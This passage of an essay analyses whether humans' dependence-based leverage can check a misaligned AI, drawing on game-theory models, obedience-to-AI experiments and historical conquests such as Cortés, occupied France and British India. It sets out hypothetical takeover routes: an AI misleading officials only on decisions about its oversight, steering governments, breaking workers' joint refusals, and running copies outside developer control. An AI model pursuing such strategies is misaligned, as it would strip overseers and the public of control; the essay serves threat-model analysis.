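With invented values of 10, 2 and 6, the condition becomes $8\delta \ge 4$, so an AI that values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's will tax. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expected its developers to replace it within a year would have a much shorter future to consider, and today's developers replace their models often.

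Thompson concludes that people lose everything only when they can't punish the AI or leave, and the AI is impatient. But in two of the three weaker situations, the AI never pays for anything. He also says the same logic covers slavery, since a patient slave owner would keep workers healthy so that they produce more. If an AI didn't need human output, most of the model wouldn't apply, and Thompson suggests that people might then have to pay it to stop harming them.

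The model also treats humanity as one person, but the threat to make only enough zinc for subsistence fails if some people produce more because they want the money. The model also keeps the payoffs fixed, although trade could change them and weaken people's leverage even while benefiting them every year. Suppose theft would cost people 100 and punishing it would cost 60, so the AI trades. If people come to rely on the AI's wages and services, cutting its electricity costs them more because they lose those too. If the cost of punishment rises by 15 a year, it reaches 105 after three years, which is more than the theft would cost. The threat then stops being credible, and the AI no longer has to pay.

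The AI could also pay people for work that helps end its dependence on them. Y Combinator's page *RentAHuman*, about a startup it invested in, lists recording household chores to train robots among the jobs the site has already arranged. If that training succeeds, each recording people are paid to make slightly reduces the need for their work.

### Whether pay is leverage or a substitute for it

An AI that pays people probably needs their work or finds paying cheaper than the alternatives. Pay is therefore evidence of dependence, and in Thompson's first case the AI pays because people could punish it if it didn't. But workers who threaten to leave may win only higher wages, without changing the AI's goals. The test of their leverage over those goals is whether they could win a demand that money can't satisfy, such as letting outside inspectors examine the system.

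The workers would also have to hold out long enough. In the earlier worked example, the AI's spare parts and fuel last 8 weeks, so the crew would lose 8 weeks' wages before the AI suffered any damage. A technician with a month's savings would have to go back halfway through. High pay can make a long refusal easier if people save it, because a crew with a year's wages in the bank can refuse for much longer than the AI's supplies last. It can make refusal harder if people take on larger mortgages. An AI could also design payments to break a joint refusal, but the need for ordinary wages may be enough to break it when most households have little saved.

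A company is more likely to refuse to supply the AI if it could survive without the AI's business. A gear maker that sells 5% of its output to the AI can afford to refuse the next order. If the AI buys 80%, refusing might bankrupt the company, and its managers will probably look for reasons to think the AI is harmless.

### What others can cut off

People other than those who supply an AI could stop it, because they handle its money. An AI agent also has no legal personality, meaning that the law doesn't recognize it as someone who can own property, sign contracts or be sued. JURIST's commentary therefore raises the question of whom a worker has a contract with and can sue. At Andon Market, that is Andon Labs, so the shop would lose its staff if the company withdrew.

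| What the AI relies on | Who can cut it off | What would weaken the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| An account on a hiring site | The site | Software that registers again under another name |
| Wages and supplier payments | Banks, payment services, whoever holds money in escrow, regulators | Payment in cryptocurrency |
| A company to employ people and sign contracts | Its owners, a court or a regulator | Other companies willing to act for the AI |
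| Access to the AI model | The developer | Copies that run outside the developer's control |
| Legal personality | Legislatures, by not granting it | A company that has it and does whatever the AI decides |

How a site pays people affects whether it can block the payments. RentAHuman at first paid through cryptocurrency wallets without the usual safeguards, according to The News International. It now holds payments in escrow until the requester approves the work, so it can block them. But someone would have to notice a reason to block one, and Mehta and Deshkumar found that postings asking for 100 fraudulent accounts had stayed up for their full term.

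A bank or payment service has reasons not to freeze a company's account, since it earns fees from the account and could be sued if the company is legitimate. But it would lose only one customer, which is less than the livelihood a worker gives up by refusing to work, and a regulator that orders the freeze loses even less.

A payment freeze would also affect workers whom no evidence could convince. Few people keep working for long without wages, whatever they think of their employer's goals, so an AI that relies on paid workers would be vulnerable to a freeze. But the workers might blame the regulator for their missing wages and demand that the payments resume, and the AI would have a strong reason to encourage them.

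## Asking who gives the orders

The fourth of the five questions, authority, is who commands the people an AI depends on and whether the AI steers those in command. Most people at work don't decide for themselves whether the work should go on. A technician who gets an instruction from a manager usually assumes someone higher up has thought about it. A regulator that could freeze an AI's payments will do so only if somebody there decides to, and that person may take advice from the same AI.

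In the worked example of a site with 10,000 maintenance workers, a refusal needed more than 5,000 of them. A few managers could have the same effect by ordering a shutdown. Suppose, for illustration, that every manager there directs ten people, so that one head directs ten senior managers, each responsible for 1,000 workers through two further layers. If the head ordered a shutdown, the site could close without anyone having to persuade the technicians. If the head wouldn't, six of the ten senior managers could close it by telling their own people to stop.

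An AI that wants the site to stay open has a much easier job if it can influence those eleven. The crew keeps working by default, so the AI only has to make sure that nobody in charge tells them to stop, which doesn't require any strange orders.

### Three ways to steer an officeholder

The least dramatic way for an AI to influence orders is to advise the people who give them. A minister who asks an AI for help gets a few options, a forecast for each, and perhaps a draft of the order. The minister chooses and signs, but only from options the AI selected. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect politicians to turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them, and what the law already is. A misaligned AI could advise well on almost everything and mislead only on the few decisions that affect its power supply or its oversight.

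People can follow machine advice even when it makes their decisions worse. UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes simulated drone strikes in which participants first chose for themselves and then heard a robot's unreliable advice. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices only about 50%, although the researchers had shown them pictures of children and other civilians to make them take the task seriously. A minister has more time and other advisers, but those advisers may keep their doubts to themselves. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* covers an experiment from two German business schools in which managers wanted decision-makers to follow AI advice even when it was poor. Asking a second AI helps only if its errors are independent, and another copy of the same model would probably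 make the same errors.

Delegation goes further, because the system decides without asking anyone. Companies already let software assign shifts, and Luna hired the staff of a shop. Kulveit and colleagues list reasons for governments to do the same. Governments fear falling behind rival states and want cheaper administration, and rulers may prefer officials who can't build up a following. Delegation replaces a person who might have objected with a system that may be less likely to object. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that AI systems are often more willing than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

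Whoever delegated a decision can usually take it back, but this gets harder with time. If a benefits office has let go of everyone who knew how to assess a claim, it can regain control only by stopping payments while it trains new staff.

In the third case, an alliance, a ruler knows what the AI is and protects it anyway. The AI might offer surveillance, strategy or money in return, and everyone who obeys the ruler would, in effect, be working for the AI. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) assesses the risk that a small group, or even one person, could seize power with advanced AI. A commenter on the paper argued that anyone who tried this would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. That seems right once the plot has succeeded, but until then the AI depends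 on a single person who wants power and may turn on it, which gives that person more leverage than any technician has.

### When the law requires people to work

An AI that steered a government could also use existing laws that limit when people can refuse to work. Democracies have passed three main kinds of these laws so that strikes don't leave people without hospitals or heating.

The first is a ban on strikes. New York's Taylor Law forbids public employees to strike, but in February 2025 thousands of the state's prison officers walked out anyway. The governor sent in the National Guard to do their work, and when the strike ended after about three weeks, the state dismissed some 2,000 officers who hadn't gone back. The law covers only public employees, so it wouldn't apply to the crew of a private data center.

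A back-to-work order is meant to end a strike that has started. Section 107 of the Canada Labour Code lets a minister direct a labor board to send strikers back and impose arbitration. In August 2025 the minister used it within hours of a walkout by more than 10,000 Air Canada flight attendants. Their union defied the order and reached a deal with the airline three days after the strike began.

Requisition is the most direct kind of order, since it requires particular people to report for work. In France a prefect, the state's local representative, can do this in an emergency, and anyone who refuses risks six months in prison. Prefects used the power in October 2022 to get fuel moving during a refinery strike. But in April 2023 a court in Rouen suspended a requisition order against strikers at a refinery in Normandy because it infringed the right to strike.

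In New York and Canada the state could threaten people but couldn't make them do the work. Legal compulsion works better against a small or divided group that the state can replace than against a large, united one. The French case shows that an AI steering a ministry would also have to deal with judges.

As more of society relies on data centers, governments might find it easier to apply these powers to them. The British government classed data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The classification didn't restrict strikes, but if hospitals and payment systems ran on the same site as a misaligned AI, a government could sincerely believe that the site's crew must not walk out. The same government could also use emergency powers against the AI, perhaps by ordering the site to shut down.

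### What a state owes to the people it needs

Kulveit and colleagues describe two things that keep a state roughly in line with what its citizens want. One is elections and other ways for people to state their wishes. The other is the state's need for people to run its economy and administration, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. A state that needs skilled workers has to educate them, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security forces, and they can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence may matter more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

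A rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue, depends less on its citizens than other states do. Its government doesn't need much tax from citizens, so citizens take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. If AI systems came to produce most of a country's output, taxes on AI profits could have the same effect as oil revenue.

While AI still depends on human labor, so do the taxes on its profits. If AI companies paid 70% of a state's taxes, a walkout by the people who keep the data centers running would threaten most of the state's revenue, much as a strike by oil workers can in an oil state. The government would have to listen to those workers more than before, and could listen to everyone else less.

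One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that a state may still need workers after its decisions stop following their wishes. Their argument mainly concerns what happens when that need disappears. It doesn't show that being needed is enough to give people a say, and they point out that states have revoked rights and committed genocide while still relying on human labor. A government that needs workers has to keep enough of them alive, trained and willing to turn up, as Thompson's patient slave owner would. This limits how badly it can treat its workers as a group, but it doesn't let them decide whether a particular data center stays connected to the grid. A government steered by an AI could run good schools and hold regular elections, and still make the wrong decision about the data center every time.

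The reply seems right, although an AI's need for human workers still has some value as a check on it. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments rely on widespread voluntary compliance, not constant force, to collect taxes and keep order. People who learned that an AI was steering their government could withdraw that compliance if enough of them acted together.

Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* doubt that people would lose control. They argue that shareholders, directors and presidents want to keep their power, so each would reject an arrangement that took it away, even without coordinating. Those people could also ask AI systems how to protect their interests, and would get useful answers unless the systems were misaligned. AI might then do nearly all the work while people decided what to do with the proceeds.

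Defenders of the paper reply with an example of two rival teams. Both ask their AI to make them as powerful as possible, but the second adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. The defenders expect the first team to win and its people to lose control. The critics see no reason why only one team should survive. They also think the condition would barely weaken the second team, because an AI that did what its users wanted could compete just as hard and still leave the final decisions to them.

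The critics have the stronger argument if the AI does what its users want. If the AI is misaligned, an officeholder who asks it how to stay in control gets an answer that serves the AI, and the habit of asking becomes the problem. The critics also claim only that some people would keep power. If those people were a few owners and officials, technicians might still have no say, though they would at least be taking orders from people.

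### Replacing the people who might refuse

*AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers what could happen if people were no longer needed. Today even dictators rely on others, since armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. These people and other workers have sometimes defeated coups by refusing to cooperate. AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could let a small group stage a coup without them. Davidson and his co-authors think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that such coups could happen even in established democracies.

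An AI that steers officeholders leaves the same soldiers and civil servants in their jobs. The table compares the two cases.

| | AI replaces soldiers and officials | Soldiers and officials stay at their posts |
|---|---|---|
| What the takeover requires | Machines that can do their work | Control over the people who command them |
| Orders it can give | Almost any | Orders that staff already accept as normal |
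| People who could still refuse | Those who build, supply and repair the machines | Everyone in the chain of command |
| What an outsider might notice | Purchases of autonomous weapons, large staff cuts | Perhaps nothing |

The second case could come much sooner, because it doesn't have to wait for robots. It is also more fragile, because people can refuse orders. Emerson's dean could not have got a car polished, and soldiers might well refuse to arrest a parliament. But an AI trying to keep running may never need to give orders like these. A civil servant could approve a building permit or postpone an inspection, both ordinary acts, without suspecting anything.

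Human officials who think they are modernizing the army could sign ordinary purchase orders for the machines that later replace its soldiers. Anyone relying on the conscience of soldiers or civil servants should therefore work out which orders the AI needs them to obey, and whether any of those orders would trouble them.

### Whether people obey machines

Experimenters have also tested whether people would obey an AI that gave orders in its own name. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, gave 977 American adults a task with a pointless rule. Each person saw 20 coins, each worth 10 cents, and one disappeared every second. They could press a button at any time to keep what was left, but the rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus. That took 12 seconds, so obeying cost \$1.20 out of a possible \$2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it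 harmed no one.

When told that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% of participants obeyed it, compared with 63.9% when told that another participant had. Suri and colleagues note that earlier experiments with rules set by people found similar rates. People seem to follow a rule because it exists, regardless of who wrote it. But the researchers presented the rule in both cases, so participants may have been obeying the researchers. Participants also had only about a dollar at stake, while a power engineer asked to ignore evidence of a takeover would have far more to consider.

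People vary in how readily they obey an AI. *When Humans Obey AI* presents a ten-item questionnaire that measures this, developed over six studies with a total of 972 participants. In the last study, a chatbot running on GPT-4o told people to cheat in a dice game, and those who had scored higher on the questionnaire cheated more. An AI choosing which officials to work through would presumably get more obedience from high scorers.

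An experiment is closer to real employment when people work under a manager for longer than a few seconds. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) hired 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. A manager rated each attempt as beginner, intermediate or advanced work, which paid 0, 20 or 50 cents. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI that applied rules written by people paid 18 cents, about 40% less, yet its workers rated their treatment as no less fair and were just as motivated. A second AI, trained on other people's ratings of gameplay videos, cut pay by about 60%, and fairness ratings and motivation fell.

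Dong and colleagues suggest that people take a low rating from a machine less personally because they don't think the machine means any disrespect. If so, workers might tolerate more from an AI manager than from a human one, up to a point. But the experiment lasted about 40 minutes, most of the players were young men, and they couldn't talk to each other, whereas real workers can compare their pay.

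People worked more slowly under a robot than under a human in a 2025 experiment by Konrad Maj and colleagues in Poland, described in SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss*. Participants changed the extensions of computer files, a very dull job, while a human or a humanoid robot called Pepper urged them on whenever they paused. Under the human, 75% obeyed, compared with 63% under the robot. They completed an average of 355 files with the human and 224 with the robot. The university's account doesn't include the number of participants. For an AI that depends on human labor, the drop in output could matter as much as the refusals.

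An older experiment found no difference between obedience to a human and to a robot. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) describes a mild version of Stanley Milgram's 1960s test, in which an authority tells people to give electric shocks to someone in the next room. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. Twenty people took orders from a professor and twenty from a robot. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when robot tells them* reports that about 90% of each group obeyed. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a real gap as large as the 12 points in the file experiment. The university laboratory setting may also have made the robot seem more authoritative.

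Other results are mixed. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people complied more with a robot that had no authority over them, and another in which people working with a human and a robot followed whichever had been put in charge. People were also less willing to accept punishment from a robot. Together, the experiments suggest that many people would follow routine instructions from a machine, though perhaps with less effort.

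An AI that works through human officeholders can avoid the problem, since its instructions arrive under a human name. It then relies on the officeholders to pass them on unchanged, and Dong and colleagues' experiment also provides some evidence on whether they would. In a further group, human managers saw the first AI's recommendation before they rated each worker. On its own, that AI rated 1% of attempts as advanced. Managers without its advice gave that rating to 46%, and managers who saw the advice gave it to 31%, so they moved only about a third of the way toward the AI. The pay they gave did not differ significantly from the pay given by managers who had no AI.

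These managers were expert players who could judge a pickaxe for themselves. A minister reading a forecast of electricity demand may lack that kind of knowledge and could defer to the AI much more, as the participants in the drone simulation did. So it is worth finding out whether the officeholder could have reached the decision without the AI, and when they last overruled it. An officeholder who has never overruled the AI may have received only good advice, but nobody has yet seen what they would do with bad advice.

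## Checking the answer against rulers who depended on the ruled

The Minecraft players worked for an AI manager for about 40 minutes and could leave whenever they liked. Conquest is a longer and harsher test. Conquerors were often few and couldn't dig the mines or run the railways themselves, so they needed the labor of people who had good reason to hate them. If dependence alone gave people leverage, such rulers should not have lasted long.

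### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three conquests from the early 1500s to argue that a small AI could take over without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, in an empire of several million people. He reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, took the emperor hostage and ruled the city through him for a time. When the city rose against him, he fought his way out with heavy losses and took shelter in Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies for the final assault in May 1521. In the discussion of his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo put the allies' share of the army at 98%, slightly lower than those figures imply.

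Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, held him for months and gave orders through him. After killing him, the Spanish ruled through puppets. One of these, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements and besieged the capital, Cuzco, but couldn't retake it. The Spanish there would probably have lost without their Andean allies, who numbered fewer than 1,000 when the siege began and over 4,000 later, after two of Manco's brothers changed sides.

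The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His enemies sometimes had more cannon than he did. He wanted ports rather than empires, so we can learn less from his case about keeping a population at work.

Kokotajlo credits these victories to slightly better technology and to skill in strategy and diplomacy. In the talk he describes military takeover as convincing people to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next, and people join the claimant they expect others to join. He imagines an AI version in which people with AI advisers defeat other people, and the advisers become the real rulers.

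After conquering Peru, the Spanish kept its people at work by adapting the mita, an Inca system that required communities to send men in turn to build, farm and fight. In the 1570s the Spanish viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, turned it into a draft for the silver mines at Potosí, which took about one adult man in seven each year from the communities it covered. Local lords, the kurakas, had organized labor for the Incas and now had to deliver the miners. The draft lasted until 1812. Many people escaped it by leaving their home villages, since migrants were exempt, but this increased the burden on those who stayed.

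A commenter on the talk doubted that such conquests are worthwhile, because a conqueror who works through local elites has only loose control and can't easily make the old institutions do anything new. That is a handicap for a ruler who wants to transform a country. An AI would have less trouble with it, because existing institutions already supply power, chips and repairs.

### Disease, luck and allies

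The most common objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that disease explains the conquests. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, pointed out that smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett argued that a state that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command, so the number of survivors matters little.

Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had no help from disease, and that even if disease had killed 90% of the local population, the Spanish would still have been vastly outnumbered. He added that smallpox struck Mexico only after Cortés had captured the emperor and allied with Tlaxcala. He first amended his post to say that such conquests happen in times of chaos, then withdrew the amendment after reading three history books. His answer works better for Mexico than for Peru, where the epidemic and the war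 it caused came before the conquest.

Kokotajlo may also have picked unusual successes. He answers that three such conquerors from one small region in one generation can't be a coincidence, and that he had predicted a third case before he found Afonso. But he was looking for another successful conqueror, so his search couldn't turn up failures. When someone at the talk asked about failures, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered the Americas and starved, though he thought they had found no empire to conquer. He claims only that such conquests are "occasionally possible", and the three cases support that.

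The allies also had their own aims. Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades and presumably saw the Spanish as useful in its war. On this view, a native coalition defeated the Aztecs with Spanish help, and the Spanish ended up in power. They later broke treaties with their allies, although Tlaxcala kept some privileges. The objection weakens the picture of 500 brilliant adventurers, but it fits well with the reply to the argument from dependence, because people can serve a ruler's purposes while pursuing their own.

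Kokotajlo opens his post by saying that he is not a historian and calls his explanation of the Spaniards' success a non-expert guess. His later reading made him more confident, but he never claimed that the cases prove anything about AI.

The Aztecs also depended on their subjects, who supplied much of the food and all the drinking water for Tenochtitlan, their capital on an island in a salty lake. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire*, an undergraduate paper based on accounts by Nahuatl-speaking writers, describes an empire that left local governments in place and kept few garrisons, relying on fear of its army to keep tribute flowing. In Gardiner's account, Spanish weapons and disease destroyed the belief that the Aztecs could not be beaten, and the subject cities had no loyalty to keep them on the Aztecs' side.

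### Occupied France

Evidence from silver mines may not apply to power stations. According to one school of thought, a conqueror can't profit from a modern economy, because its output depends on skilled people who can work slowly, make deliberate mistakes or walk out. On this view, nationalism gives them a reason to do so, and coercing them costs the conqueror more than their work is worth. This is the same argument as the one about an AI's dependence on human workers, with an occupying army in place of the AI.

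Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, tested that view on Germany's occupations in both world wars, the Japanese empire, Soviet control of Eastern Europe and the 1923 occupation of Germany's Ruhr region, where many workers refused to cooperate. He concluded that a ruthless occupier can exploit an industrial society, and that economic development helps because it gives the occupier more ways to punish people economically and repress opposition, and gives people more reason to collaborate. A family in a city, for example, can't live long without wages and ration cards, while a farmer may be able to hide some grain. Liberman thought it conservative to value a conquered industrial country at half a committed ally economically. He found that conquest was unprofitable when the occupier lacked the will to be ruthless, put geopolitical aims before profit, held a poor territory or had too little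 time.

After the armistice of June 1940, Marshal Pétain's government in Vichy kept control of economic policy in France, Germany's richest conquest. *How Occupied France Financed its own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) describes how Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than it cost, and set an exchange rate that made French goods cheap for Germans. The French state raised the money through taxes, bonds and money creation, and German buyers then spent it in France. A factory owner who sold to them received real francs, but French taxpayers and savers had supplied them.

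| Year | Payments to Germany as a share of French GDP |
|---|---|
| 1940 (part of the year) | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part of the year) | 27.9% |

These shares are too high because official GDP leaves out the black market. On the other hand, the payments exclude goods that Germans seized without compensation. Over the whole occupation, France paid 111% of its 1939 GDP, while Germany paid 83% of a year's GDP in reparations between 1923 and 1931. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White estimate in *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008) that the payments forced a severe cut in consumption. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, they conclude that France probably paid about as much as a victor can extract while leaving a state intact.

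Germany needed few people of its own to collect this. The armistice obliged the French government to make its officials follow German regulations, so prefects and tax offices kept working. Chemins de mémoire, a French government site on the history of the country's wars, reports that the military police, the largest German police force in occupied France, had 6,000 men at the end of 1941. More than 20 million people lived in the occupied zone. Part of the military police's job was to oversee the French police. Other German units guarded railways and hunted the Resistance, and the German army backed all of them.

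Most French institutions kept working. White, in *The long shadow of Vichy*, attributes the steady flow of resources to general collaboration by the remaining political and economic elite and passive acquiescence by most of the population. The reasons differed by group:

- Ministers thought a French government would do less damage than direct German rule. Yves Bouthillier, the finance minister, hoped that a stable economy would earn France a place in Germany's new Europe.
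- Firms found it profitable to sell to Germany at the official exchange rate. The government wanted a heavy tax on those profits, but Germany resisted and the rate stayed low.
- Workers needed wages, and from late 1943 a job in a protected factory could keep a man from being drafted to work in Germany.
- Police chiefs wanted to keep authority over their own forces. In July 1942 French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in Paris, including more than 4,000 children, for deportation. Very few survived.

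So even police officers carried out extraordinary orders. Their obedience is evidence against expecting staff to refuse when an order becomes monstrous. The Paris police had a familiar chain of command, an official list of names and a government that many of them considered legitimate.

Drafting workers met more resistance. In February 1943 Vichy made labor service in Germany compulsory for young men, and many thousands went into hiding, some of them with the Resistance. The same men might have kept making parts for German aircraft in a French factory, but the draft required them to leave home and gave them a specific order to refuse.

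In *Vassals can be good for you*, a skeptical review of Liberman's book, Danchev asks whether conquest pays in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra. These examples don't refute Liberman's claim, because none of them was a rich industrial economy captured in working order. But they do show that the claim leaves out most conquests, which are unlike the conquest of France in 1940.

The French case also doesn't show that such extraction would have lasted. France's economy shrank sharply under the payments, and the Germans took the largest share in 1943, when they urgently needed as much as they could get. A ruler planning for the longer term would have taken less, as Thompson's patient AI does. But Allied armies, not refusals to work, ended the occupation after four years, and an AI that expected to build its own robots within a decade might not need people's labor for much longer than four years.

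### British rule in India

British rule in India lasted nearly two centuries and began with a private company, the East India Company. In 1757 one of its officers, Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. He won partly because Mir Jafar, who commanded much of the ruler's army, had secretly agreed to change sides. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and the company began to pay for its army with Indian revenue.

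By about 1900 the Indian Civil Service, the elite corps that ran the administration, had roughly 1,000 members for about 300 million people. Almost all were British. Indians held the great majority of posts below them, working as clerks, policemen and tax collectors. More than 500 princes governed about two-fifths of the territory under British supervision, and in Bengal landlords collected rent from farmers and paid the government a fixed tax. A prince or landlord who helped to end British rule risked losing his own position.

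The army was the company's weak point. In 1857 the company had about 45,000 British soldiers and more than 200,000 Indian ones. That spring, soldiers in the Bengal army refused new rifle cartridges because they believed the cartridges were greased with cow and pig fat, which would violate Hindu and Muslim rules. The refusals grew into a rebellion across northern India. Britain won with the help of several princes and Indian troops from other regions. It had learned how far it depended on Indian soldiers, so it paid to keep about one British soldier for every two Indian ones, and it put nearly all the artillery in British hands.

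Mohandas Gandhi argued in 1909 that the British held India only because Indians cooperated with them. He tested this in 1920 with a campaign asking people to leave government schools and courts, give up British honors and boycott foreign cloth, and he promised self-rule within a year. Many students and lawyers joined, but few officials resigned and the taxes kept coming in. Gandhi called off the campaign in February 1922 after a crowd killed 22 policemen. A second campaign began in 1930 with illegal salt-making, and the government jailed some 60,000 people. It then negotiated with Gandhi, and by 1937 elected Indian ministers ran the provinces, though Britain kept control of the army and central finances.

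In August 1942 Gandhi's Congress party demanded that Britain leave India at once. The government arrested the party's leaders within hours, and crowds cut railway and telegraph lines. Britain used dozens of battalions to restore order within a few months, and most Indian soldiers and policemen obeyed the government.

This changed after the war. In February 1946 thousands of Indian sailors mutinied in Bombay and other ports. Britain had stopped recruiting for the Indian Civil Service during the war, and Indian officials could see that Congress politicians would soon be their employers. Late that year the viceroy, Lord Wavell, drew up a plan to withdraw in stages because he doubted that he could govern for much longer. Britain left in August 1947. Historians still argue about how much credit noncooperation deserves. Britain was also nearly bankrupt, its voters had elected a government willing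 to leave, and violence between Hindus and Muslims was spreading. Noncooperation made rule more expensive and built an organization that could take over, but it didn't shut down the administration in 1922, 1930 or 1942.

### What an AI would share with these rulers

Like these rulers, an AI could rule with small numbers and through existing hierarchies, and it might do both better. A British official in charge of a million people could visit few of their villages and might speak their language badly. Many copies of an AI could read every village's records in every language, so its control through local officials could be tighter.

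But conquerors had soldiers. The 6,000 German military policemen had the support of an army that had just defeated France. An AI that depends on people has no soldiers and would have to use the forces of a state it steers. The essay *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* suggests that AIs that need some human cooperation might use torture to make groups submit, as Cortés used terror, while a much stronger AI wouldn't need to. If so, an AI could treat people worse because it needed them. Until it had robots to carry out the torture, though, it would need people to do it, and they could refuse too.

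Conquerors also had a homeland. Kokotajlo thinks the Spanish and Portuguese did most of the conquering without help from home, but they could still sail back. If every Indian railway worker had walked out, Britain would have lost money and influence, but its own factories would have kept running. An AI's chips sit among the people it would rule, and a crew that cut off the cooling would stop the AI itself. A refusal would therefore hit it harder than it hit Britain or Germany. Tenochtitlan is a closer comparison because the city itself depended on water from outside.

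Conquerors wanted land, silver and servants, and they took so much that people noticed. An AI that wanted only electricity and chips might take a far smaller share of output than Germany did, and pay for it. Conquerors also grew old, quarreled and went home. Pizarro's men fought a civil war, and British voters lost interest in holding India. Nobody knows whether an AI would be as likely to give up.

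In all these cases, including Bengal and Paris, people also knew who ruled them. This history can therefore show whether people will keep working for a ruler they recognize, but not how they would behave if they didn't know who ruled them.

### When dependent rulers lasted

| Rulers | Who kept people working for them | What ended their rule |
|---|---|---|
| Aztecs over subject cities | The cities' own governments | Defection to Cortés, with disease and Spanish weapons |
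| Spanish in Peru | Puppet emperors, then kurakas | Wars of independence in the 1820s |
| Germans in France | The Vichy government and its officials | Allied invasion |
| British in India | Princes, landlords, Indian officials and soldiers | Withdrawal in 1947, after noncooperation and a costly war |

The rulers who lasted asked mostly for work that people already did, through officials they already obeyed. The mita and the Bengal land tax were old obligations, now owed to new rulers. The greased cartridges and the labor draft to Germany were new demands, and they met the strongest resistance. The Paris arrests show that this is only a tendency. Still, an AI would probably run more risk by ordering a crew abroad than by asking the crew to keep the pumps running.

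It also mattered whether intermediaries had a better alternative to serving the ruler. Kurakas, princes and Vichy ministers all stood to lose if the ruler fell. The Aztecs' subject cities had put up with tribute for decades, and many changed sides once Cortés offered an alliance that looked strong enough to win. Similarly, a company that supplies a misaligned AI is more likely to defect if a government will buy its output, cover its losses and protect its managers from lawsuits.

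Loyal forces in reserve helped every ruler in the table. Britain kept control of India in 1857 because enough soldiers stayed on its side, but by 1946 it could no longer count on their loyalty. An AI without such forces would have to avoid provoking open refusals, because it couldn't suppress one.

Whether officials expected a ruler to last may have mattered as much as force. A policeman who obeys to protect his career has a reason to please the next ruler once he thinks the current one is leaving. Indian officials had obeyed through three campaigns of noncooperation, but by 1946 they knew that Britain would go. Similarly, if a government set a believable date for disconnecting an AI, some of the managers who keep it running might start cooperating with inspectors well before then, even if no technician had stopped work.

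## Judging whether enough people could refuse together

An Indian clerk who resigned in protest in 1930 would have lost his salary without ending British rule. The last of the five questions, coordination, is about people in that position. Suppose the 10,000 people who maintain the data centers in the earlier example know that the AI there is misaligned and want to stop it, but no manager will order a shutdown. The data centers can run with 5,000 of them, so more than 5,000 have to refuse to work. They could all still keep working, because anyone who refused alone would lose their pay without stopping the AI.

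### One refusal among thousands

Suppose, for illustration, that refusing costs a worker \$8,000, or 8 weeks' wages, and that stopping the AI is worth \$50,000 to each worker, including those who don't refuse. A worker's best choice then depends on what the others do.

| Others who refuse | Result for a worker who refuses | Result for a worker who keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 | Loses \$8,000 | \$0 |
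| Exactly 5,000 | Gains \$42,000 | \$0 |
| More than 5,000 | Gains \$42,000 | Gains \$50,000 |

Refusing is the better choice only in the middle row, where the worker is pivotal, meaning that their single choice decides whether the refusal succeeds. In the bottom row the worker does better by free riding, which means enjoying the gain while others pay for it. If $q$ is the chance of being pivotal, refusing pays only if

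$q \times 50{,}000 > 8{,}000$

So $q$ has to be above 16%. If each of the other 9,999 workers has a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that exactly 5,000 of them do is about 0.8%. Refusing then gains a worker about \$400 on average and costs \$8,000. If each of the others has only a 45% chance of refusing, the chance that one worker's refusal decides the outcome is practically zero.

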